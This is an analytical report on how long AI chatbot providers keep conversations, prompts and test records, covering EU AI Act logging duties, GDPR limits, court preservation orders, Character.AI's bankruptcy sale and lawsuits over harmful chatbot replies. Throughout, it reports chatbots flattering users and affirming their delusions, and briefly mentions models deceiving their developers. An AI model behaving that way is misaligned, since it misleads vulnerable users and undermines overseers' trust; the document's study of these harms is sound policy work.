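Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system in use. The article specifies the contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. It lists no fields for a chatbot, so it doesn't expressly require logs to include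 the conversation, the system prompt or the model version.

| Article | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | Until ten years after the system went on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |

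The company must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A company that often receives complaints after nine months would find it hard to defend deleting logs after six. Other EU or national law can set a different period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, so the bank's compliance staff would have to check that law as well.

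The documents kept for ten years could help answer some of the questions about a launch like that of HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. They include a description of what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevant changes over its lifetime, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The list doesn't mention testers' objections or the reasons for overruling them. A provider that never tested for sycophancy would have no results to keep. Because the ten years run from the system's launch, a provider that read the rule literally could delete a test report from the ninth year after a year.

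None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new dates and adds that systems on the market by then are exempt unless the provider substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

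Providers replace the models behind their chatbots so often that the exemption may not protect them for long. It is less clear whether a new system prompt would count as a significant change in design, though in the mortgage case a new prompt template was enough to make the chatbot sycophantic.

### Whether a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk

Annex III doesn't mention companionship, emotional support or personal advice. It does list emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, so a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from her messages is not covered.

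The bank's chatbot is a borderline case. The annex covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, and recommending a mortgage is not quite the same thing. If the chatbot used the customer's income to tell her whether she would qualify, the bank would have a much weaker argument that the rules didn't apply. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasoning before launch, and a later reviewer could use that record.

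ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could come under the rules by a different route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses, and therefore as high-risk, if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them. A company that advertises its chatbot for almost any task would have difficulty arguing that it was not intended for screening job applicants.

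The European Commission published this draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft also describes the high-risk category as limited and proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with including nearly every general assistant. Providers of the large chatbots would still be wise to prepare for December 2027, because they cannot recover logs they did not keep.

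A companion app that offers only role-play would probably remain outside the category, because it fits none of the listed uses. This is a serious gap, since some of the worst allegations about chatbots involve an app of this kind.

### What the GDPR allows

The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in force. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of days, but the company must be able to justify the period it chooses. If a company keeps chats to investigate complaints, figures showing that one in five complaints arrives more than six months after the conversation would help justify a longer period. The possibility that the chats may be useful one day would be a poor justification.

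People can also demand that a company delete their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion or sex life, which users often share with chatbots.

The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't determine how long a company may keep the text of a conversation. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the text, so a company can't simply cite it as a reason to store every message. A company could reasonably satisfy both laws by keeping a bare event log for six months and deleting the conversations sooner, but the log would contain almost nothing a reviewer could use to identify sycophancy. A provider that wants to keep conversations to investigate sycophancy should name it as a risk, explain why the investigation requires the text, and base the retention period on that need.

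### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

Companies can change their retention policies quickly. Anthropic, for example, introduced its five-year retention period only in August 2025. In late 2025, the companies' published policies for their consumer chatbots were roughly as follows.

| | Ordinary conversations | Conversations the user deletes | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
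| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them; 30 days for temporary chats | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified data | No fixed period published |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them; up to five years for training, if the user allows it | Erased from back-end systems within 30 days | Up to two years for text that breaks the usage policy; up to seven years for classifier scores |
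| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion | Removed from the account, but reviewed copies remain | Up to three years for conversations that human reviewers have seen, separated from the account |

All three policies leave most ordinary conversations under the user's control. This protects privacy, but someone ashamed of having believed a chatbot may delete the only full record of the conversation.

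The longer retention periods for flagged conversations would rarely help in a case of sycophancy. Anthropic's two-year period applies to conversations that break its usage policy, and a user who asks whether her boyfriend loves her doesn't break it, even if the answer flatters her. Anthropic can also keep its classifier scores for five years after the text is deleted. During that time, nobody can check the scores against what the user wrote, and automated labels are often wrong about individual conversations. Google separates reviewed conversations from the user's account, which protects users better but would also make it hard for a complainant to find her own conversation.

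These policies cover users' data, so they don't set retention periods for system prompts or old models. But in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights would make it possible to replay a conversation years later, if someone had also kept the full input.

### Six months tested against events

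If OpenAI had deleted its logs after exactly six months, it could have erased a conversation with HH from 25 April 2025 on 25 October. The New York Times published its investigation of the update in November, when it would have been too late to compare it with the logs. A group of US attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs on 9 December, 45 days after the logs could have been erased.

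Lawsuits provide a few more dates. The table includes the cases of two teenagers who died by suicide: Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. It also includes the case of Allan Brooks, whose transcript shows ChatGPT repeatedly assuring him that his discovery was real.

| Case | Period of use or of the episode | Formal action | Delay from the start | Delay from the end |
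|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 25 to 29 April 2025 | Attorneys general's letter, 9 December 2025 | 7½ months | Just over 7 months |
| Setzer | April 2023 to February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 18 months | 8 months |
| Raine | September 2024 to April 2025 | Lawsuit, August 2025 | 11 to 12 months | 4½ months |
| Brooks | May 2025 | Lawsuit, November 2025 | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 months |

With a strict six-month limit, the companies could have deleted all of Setzer's conversations and about the first five months of Raine's before their families sued. A rolling limit deletes the oldest messages first, and in long cases like these, a reviewer needs those messages to see how a conversation escalated. None of the companies applied such a limit, and both families' complaints quote from the chats.

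Four cases are too few to estimate how long complaints usually take. They also underrepresent people whose records had already disappeared, who are less likely to find a lawyer or a journalist, so the usual delay may be longer than these cases suggest. A bank might see much shorter delays, though, because a bad mortgage recommendation takes less time to understand than a suicide or a delusion. The cases do show that six months is sometimes too short, so it is not a safe default for conversations that could contain serious harm.

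### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's articles. OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked it to. The Times and other publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats, so the remaining logs would understate the copying.

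On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that were due to be deleted after 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts and most developers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers whose contracts with OpenAI ruled out any storage.

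OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. OpenAI said that it stored the chats separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team access them.

In October the parties agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new chats, and Wang approved. The duty had lasted about four and a half months, until 26 September. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion schedule, but had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

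Keeping a sample of chats would have been better from the start. The publishers needed only a representative sample, including deleted chats, to learn how often ChatGPT copies articles. If one chat in 100,000 contained a copied passage, 20 million chats would include about 200 examples. The court could have ordered OpenAI to keep a random share of deleted chats, which could have addressed the publishers' concern while leaving most users' deletions in effect.

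The order may also have preserved evidence about HH by accident. A user who deleted a flattering chat on 25 April could expect OpenAI to erase it by 25 May, but the order came on 13 May, so OpenAI may well have kept the chat. This would have been little help to the user, since OpenAI said it would use the data only to meet its legal obligations. The order also concerned the chatbot's outputs. A reviewer investigating sycophancy would need the system prompt and the memory as well, which the judge had no reason to ask for in a copyright case.

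### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to invented characters, often for weeks or months. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. It announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets.

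Disney made the opening bid for part of the business, offering $20 million to license some of the technology, without the app or the chats. The app came with a much more sensitive archive. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts it at more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that children had told the app's "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale also included IP addresses, location-related data, and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.

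States objected almost immediately, at first with limited success. On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the app and its other remaining assets. The contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling the data (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)). The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. He also did not at first require a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on selling personal data, although he encouraged the company to consider one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026)). An ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, was in place by 18 November. Her task is to review any proposed sale of user data, according to a statement from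 North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app. It offered $10 million in cash. Hong reports that the agreement neither required the bidder to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted how it could use or transfer the data. This time 42 attorneys general objected. They argued that state law barred the company from selling chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive data, and that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer.

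*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the court's latest decision came in the week before the auction, when Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs then won the auction. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and valued the bid at over $32 million. About $24.7 million of this is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company says it is not selling to a data buyer, and that the chats are moving with the app so that people can keep using their accounts. It also says the buyer will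 not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. Shannon still has to approve the sale, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding children's accounts is a real concession, but it may not cover all the chats that people wrote as minors, which the states had asked the court to protect. A child who gave a false age would have an adult account, and someone who used the app at 15 and is now 19 is no longer an under-18 user.

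The announcement also doesn't cover what will happen to the children's remaining data. If Character.AI deletes the data when it closes, it will protect millions of children from further exposure. But it may also destroy evidence that some of their families need, because the company still faces private lawsuits and official investigations, according to The News International. It would be better to let families download their children's chats first, or to have a court-appointed custodian hold the records for open cases.

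Deleting chats also does not remove what the models learned from them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. It cites earlier cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy models as well as the data they had obtained improperly. In 2022, for example, WW International had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13. Such an order would protect the children, but it would prevent anyone from replaying their conversations. A court could avoid this conflict by ordering the company to stop using the model and having a custodian keep one sealed copy until related cases end.

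According to the states' filings, which Jones cites, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. These records contain far less private information than the chats do, and they could help settle whether the company had the right to use the chats.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires member states to decide how a high-risk system's technical documentation will remain available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

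### How much evidence each extra month saves

The main argument for keeping conversations longer is that sycophancy is often noticed only later. The person affected may like the answers for months, and reviewers may not yet have a test for the problem. A company also has a motive to delete evidence of its failures, and a short retention period lets it do so without arousing suspicion. Longer retention can help an honest company too, because it can use the records to show that its chatbot gave a sensible warning which the user ignored.

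The argument for deleting conversations early is that almost all of them are harmless, and keeping them has drawbacks even if nobody misuses them. People may be less willing to ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner if they expect the company to store the question for years. Conversations also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to have them stored. A company can promise to use its archive only for safety, but another company may later own the archive, as Character.AI's users discovered.

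Both arguments are sound, so it helps to look at what each extension of the retention period would gain. As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million conversations a day, half of all eventual complaints arrive within six months of the conversation, and half of the remaining complaints arrive in each further six months.

| Retention period | Conversations stored at any one time | Complaints that arrive after deletion |
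|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 million | 89% |
| 6 months | 183 million | 50% |
| 12 months | 365 million | 25% |
| 24 months | 730 million | 6% |

Extending retention from 6 to 12 months saves the evidence for a quarter of all complaints and adds 182 million conversations to the archive. Extending it from 12 to 24 months saves the evidence for less than a fifth and adds 365 million. Per conversation stored, the second extension therefore saves the evidence for less than half as many complaints. The best retention period would change if complaints arrived after different delays, but as long as late complaints become steadily rarer, each extra month will save the evidence for fewer complaints while adding the same number of conversations.

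This calculation applies only to records that contain private conversations. Keeping a record of a tester's objection to a launch puts no user at risk, and a company has far fewer model launches to document than conversations to store. It makes little sense to keep both kinds of record for the same length of time.

### A schedule with four tiers

The schedule below is a proposal for a provider or deployer whose chatbot gives personal advice. It groups records by how much they reveal about users and how hard they are to replace.

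| Records | Suggested period | What supports it | What is a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records: test results, objections, approvals, waivers | Ten years after the version leaves service | Low privacy cost; the AI Act uses ten years for similar documents | The exact number, and starting the clock at retirement |
| Configuration records: model versions, system prompts, settings, graders | At least as long as any conversation or open case that used them | Replays are impossible without them | How long to keep weights once no case is open |
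| Ordinary conversations, with their full input | 12 months, or less if the user deletes them | Known cases in which six months would have been too short | Choosing 12 months rather than 9 or 18 |
| Flagged cases: complaint, transcript, replay, findings | Until the case closes, then two years or the time limit for a lawsuit, whichever is longer | Claims can follow an investigation | The two years |

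A company can easily defend keeping *decision records* for ten years because they are small and mostly about its own conduct. The staff names in them are still personal data, so the company should restrict access. It should also remove users' details from test reports and store any real conversations separately.

Deployers should ask in their contracts for providers to keep *configuration records*, including the model itself, for as long as the deployer keeps conversations, because a replay needs the model that produced the original conversation. If a bank keeps conversations for 12 months but the provider deletes the model after three, the bank can read the older conversations but can't run replays on them. Storage is not a serious obstacle for large providers. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard disk. Keeping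 the model secure, and keeping software and hardware that can still run it, would cost more than storing it.

Twelve months for *ordinary conversations* is the least certain number in the table. It would have preserved at least the final months of use in all four documented cases, but not Setzer's first six months of use. A bank that sells mortgages might want a longer period, because customers may not discover that a loan is unsuitable until their payments increase. A much shorter period would probably be enough for a homework helper. In either case, users should be able to delete a conversation earlier, and the company should offer them a copy first.

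To track trends, the company can keep a small random sample of conversations for longer. Keeping ten thousand a month for three years would give 360,000, fewer than the service in the invented example receives in a day. Staff should remove identifying details, and users should be able to opt out. The sample would help show whether a new model flatters people more than an old one did, but it would almost never include a particular complainant's conversation.

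The greatest risk with *flagged cases* is that the category becomes too large. When failures are rare, most automated flags are false alarms, so keeping every flagged conversation for years would mean storing mostly harmless ones. The company should therefore extend the retention period only after a person has confirmed the problem or the user has complained. When it deletes a conversation, it should also delete the classifier's score.

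Cases involving children are the hardest to fit into a retention schedule. In many places, the time limit for a child's lawsuit starts only when the child turns 18, so evidence about a 13-year-old could remain relevant for more than five years. But most people would want companies to delete children's conversations soonest. A reasonable compromise is to delete children's ordinary conversations early, after offering the family a copy, and to keep records of confirmed cases for the full legal period under restricted access.

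A preservation order or a credible threat of a lawsuit suspends the deletion schedule for the records concerned. Companies should prepare by building systems that can exempt one user, one model version or a random sample from deletion. A company that can only switch deletion on or off for everyone risks an order as broad as the one OpenAI received.

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with evidence by recording when each complaint arrived and when the conversation took place. They should do this even if they have already deleted the conversation, since otherwise they would count only the complaints that came in time. After a year or two, a bank would know what share of its customers complained too late, and could lengthen or shorten the 12 months accordingly.

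## How records reach regulators and courts

Even if a company keeps all its records for the right length of time, outsiders see them only if the company publishes them, a law requires a report, a court or prosecutor demands them, or an auditor gets access. Each route has gaps for sycophancy.

### The attorneys general's letter

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce consumer protection law. On 9 December 2025, a group of them wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The state attorneys general (2025) cited press reports of deaths, poisonings and hospital admissions for psychosis. They warned that the companies might be breaking state laws on defective products, risk warnings, deceptive practices and children's privacy,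 and asked them to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026.

Several of the demands would create public records or open private ones. The attorneys general want each company to:

- publish a log of incidents and the corrective measures it took
- publish a timeline for responding, for example within 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- sort complaints about sycophancy into categories and publish summary statistics
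- notify users directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs
- submit its models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review

After detecting such outputs, a company would also have to publish the specific changes it made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. OpenAI's long post about the GPT-4o update would have only partly met this demand, because it described kinds of change but did not list every change.

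The letter doesn't define an incident, which makes the public log hard to put into practice. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. If each counted as an incident, that study alone would produce about 3,400 log entries. The definition of "delusional output" is broader still and covers anything false or likely to mislead the user, so a wrong date for a battle would qualify. Each company would have to choose its own threshold, and a higher threshold would produce a shorter log.

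Notifying users is also difficult because many flags are wrong. In the earlier invented example of a million conversations, a company that wrote to every flagged user would send about eleven mistaken notices for each correct one. Being told that a chatbot may have fed your delusions is upsetting if it didn't, so a person should check the conversation first. Notification would be easier after a bad update like HH, because the company could write to everyone who had used that version, as long as it had logged who they were.

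### What the letter took from Georgetown

Much of this wording came from recommendations that Georgetown Law (2025) had published on 3 November, five weeks earlier.

| Subject | Georgetown Law | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Incident log | "Publicly log incidents and corrective measures taken" | The same, with "logging" for "log" |
| Response time | 24 hours for high-risk outputs, as an example | The same |
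| Audits | Ideally by government agencies, which should at least be able to review them | By independent third parties, with review by regulators |
| Notice to users | A "Flo notice" with specific examples | Prompt, clear and direct; no model and no examples |
| Release approvals | Publish the approval process and document who authorised deployments | Name executives responsible for releases |
| Internal research | Publish tests of memory, session length and training data | Publish safety test results before rollouts |
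| Database of AI failures | Mandatory and public | Not included |

The "Flo notice" refers to a 2021 settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required the maker of Flo, a period-tracking app, to tell users that it had disclosed their health information.

The attorneys general copied a mistake from Georgetown Law's list, which puts a sub-item about user complaints under an item on channels for employees who raise concerns. They also told companies to "perform mandatory public reporting" of datasets. "Mandatory" made sense in Georgetown's list, which was partly for policymakers, but the attorneys general can't make reporting mandatory by letter.

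Borrowing from specialists is a reasonable way to write demands quickly, but the letter weakened the one on release approvals by asking for a named executive instead of a record of each approval. A named executive gives the public someone to blame, but a record would also show what that person knew at the time. People outside OpenAI still don't know who authorised HH, and the letter's demand would not necessarily have revealed it.

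The companies' first answers were cautious. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. OpenAI described its work on recognising distress and calming conversations, but did not mention incident logs or audits. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. The attorneys general had asked for formal replies by email to four officials and did not ask the companies to publish them, so any commitments in those replies would be harder to check than public ones.

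### Reporting laws and gradual harm

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are mostly aimed at physical injury or catastrophe. They miss harms like the one in this hypothetical case. Over five months, a woman repeatedly tells a general-purpose chatbot that her colleagues are plotting against her, and it agrees a little more firmly each time. She resigns and stops speaking to her sister, who had doubted the story. She isn't injured, suicidal or diagnosed with any illness, and she likes the chatbot throughout. An expert later replays the conversations and finds that the replies depended heavily on what she wanted to hear.

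| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would her case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death | Probably not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death | Only if her condition counts as serious harm to mental health |
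| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| California SB 243 | None; operators file yearly figures on crisis referrals | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident involving one of the largest developers' models | 72 hours | No |
| New York companion law | No duty to report incidents | None | No |

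*SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents are, broadly, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A chatbot that slightly misleads millions of users would not reach any of these thresholds.

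*SB 243* took effect on the same day and covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and from July 2027 they must report each year the number of times they referred users to crisis services. The woman never mentioned suicide, so her five months would not add to that number. The law also lets people sue over an injury caused by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation, and a lawsuit could uncover records that the yearly report omits.

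Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *RAISE Act* in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It targets the same kind of large-scale danger as SB 53 and has the shortest general deadline in the table.

European law comes closer to covering sycophancy. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a serious incident under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to an outcome such as death or serious harm to someone's health. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. That description would fit HH quite well, even though a flattering chatbot hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. It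 fits less well if a provider has already measured and published how often its model flatters people, because the behaviour is then no longer unexpected.

*Article 73*, a page on a website that reproduces the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and a chatbot for personal advice may never be classed as one. The main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little effect yet.

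Under the draft guidance, the incident must also have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. The cause can be indirect. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that an AI output can trigger a report even if it led to harm through a human decision. This matters because sycophancy nearly always causes harm that way, as it did when the woman resigned with the chatbot's encouragement.

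"Probably" can still be a hard standard to meet. In the mortgage case, the replays implied a 40% chance that the customer's wish for the house caused the recommendation she received. That is below half, so a strict reading would exclude her case even if the recommendation led directly to the harm. It would also exclude every other customer in her position, although the chatbot's sycophancy caused two in five of their recommendations. For the chance to exceed half, sycophancy would have to more than double the recommendation rate, from 45% in the neutral replays to over 90%. US courts face the same problem with chemicals that raise the risk of a common disease, and some of them require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. Regulators who want to know about sycophancy should therefore ask for its effect on all users, as well as for cases in which it probably decided the outcome.

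### The code of practice in use

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best fit of these rules. Its safety and security chapter, which includes the commitment to report incidents, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. But the AI Act itself requires every provider of such a model to track and report serious incidents. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

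The full text, also on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, expressly includes serious harm to mental health. Suppose the woman in the invented case goes into hospital with psychosis, and the provider learns on 1 March that its model may have been involved.

1. By 16 March it sends an initial report with the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and its planned response.
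2. By 13 April, and at least every four weeks after that while the case is unresolved, it sends an update.
3. If it finishes its corrective measures on 1 May, it sends a final report by 30 June. This adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any related patterns.

The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years. These reports would contain much of what a good incident record should include, except the name of whoever approved the model's release. They would also depend on good logs, because a provider that had deleted the conversation could not later describe the inputs.

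The 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. A company that never connects the complaints it receives with its transcripts may never become aware. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly and got advice about personalisation settings. To guard against such ignorance, the code requires signatories to look at police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users to report incidents.

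If the woman hadn't been admitted to hospital, her case might have been a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A provider doesn't have to report a near miss unless it appears to be connected to a serious incident, so the authorities would hear about her case only after someone else had suffered serious harm.

### Transcripts as evidence in private lawsuits

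Lawsuits can reach records that no reporting law covers. Once a case gets past its early stages, it enters discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal messages. Until then, families mostly have to build their cases from the chats they can find themselves.

Matthew and Maria Raine found ChatGPT conversations on their son Adam's phone after he died by suicide at 16, and sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that their complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

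Both counts could be correct, but they don't show which flagged messages were followed by a referral. Even if each of a hundred referrals followed a different flagged message, about 277 flagged messages would have had none. Many of the referrals may also have followed messages the system never flagged. The court would learn more from a list that paired each flagged message with ChatGPT's reply.

The flags also help the family because, unlike a transcript of what Adam wrote, they are evidence that OpenAI's own systems had detected the danger. They do not establish that any employee saw them, and they are weaker evidence of knowledge if the classifier also flags many harmless messages. A court should therefore also see the classifier's error rates and what was supposed to happen after a flag.

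OpenAI holds the main record in the Connecticut litigation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. According to ConsumerAffairs, the estate alleges that ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's delusions and that OpenAI released the model despite known safety problems. The complaint relies on videos Soelberg had posted online, in which he scrolled through his chats, and alleges that OpenAI refused to give Soelberg's estate the complete history.

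The videos are a poor sample because Soelberg chose what to post, and a man who thought ChatGPT had confirmed his suspicions would naturally have posted the messages that agreed with him. The rest of the history could contain warnings that help OpenAI, or worse messages from his last days that help the family, and only the full log can show what is there. Adams, also a victim of these conversations, took no part in them, so she had no account from which her family could export anything.

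OpenAI would have had legitimate reasons to be cautious about handing over a dead user's chats, since people tell chatbots things they would never tell their relatives. But the company is also the defendant, so it shouldn't decide which messages the other side can see. A judge could examine the disputed parts privately. Providers could avoid some of these disputes by letting users name a person who may receive their chats after they die, as Apple and Google do for other account data.

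A lawsuit may also end before anyone tests the evidence. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family of Sewell Setzer III, so no jury heard the chats quoted in the family's complaint.

### The subpoena and the state lawsuits

Prosecutors have more power than families to demand documents before suing. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The subpoena covers advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, children and older people, and the company's models and policies. OpenAI said it intended to engage constructively.

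A subpoena demands information and does not establish anything about OpenAI's conduct, but it could still be the most useful way to get records about sycophancy. Documents about engagement and retention might well include A/B tests like those HH won, which could show whether OpenAI knew that users came back more often to a model that flattered them. None of the reported categories specifically covers sycophancy or release approvals, though, so the states may have to make another request.

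Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman at the start of the same month. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state relies partly on chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Its sycophancy claim is that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users makes them emotionally dependent and pushes them towards paid subscriptions (Quartz, 2026). The logs may be good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to one person, but proving that OpenAI designed flattery to sell subscriptions would require internal documents.

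On 14 October 2026, Arizona and seven other states announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI that share long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and that they treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it manipulates users to increase engagement. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

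OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and AsiaOne notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is safer. If the logs record which model version produced each reply, the court can at least separate complaints about the current product from those about earlier versions.

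Because these are deception cases, the states need to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. A dated test report that contradicted a public safety claim would be strong evidence. OpenAI could use the same kind of record in its defence if it had tested for the problem, found little and said so accurately. A company that never tested has no test records to help or hurt its case, which is one reason a court might ask why it made the claim.

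Nine state courts, counting Florida's, will consider many of the same claims in parallel. Four private suits were also filed in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states' suits, and many of the earlier private cases there are now part of a single coordinated proceeding. Coordination should help with records, since one judge can set the rules for preserving and sharing chats, while the nine state courts could each set different ones. California's suit, reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), followed in November but concerns safeguards for AI agents.

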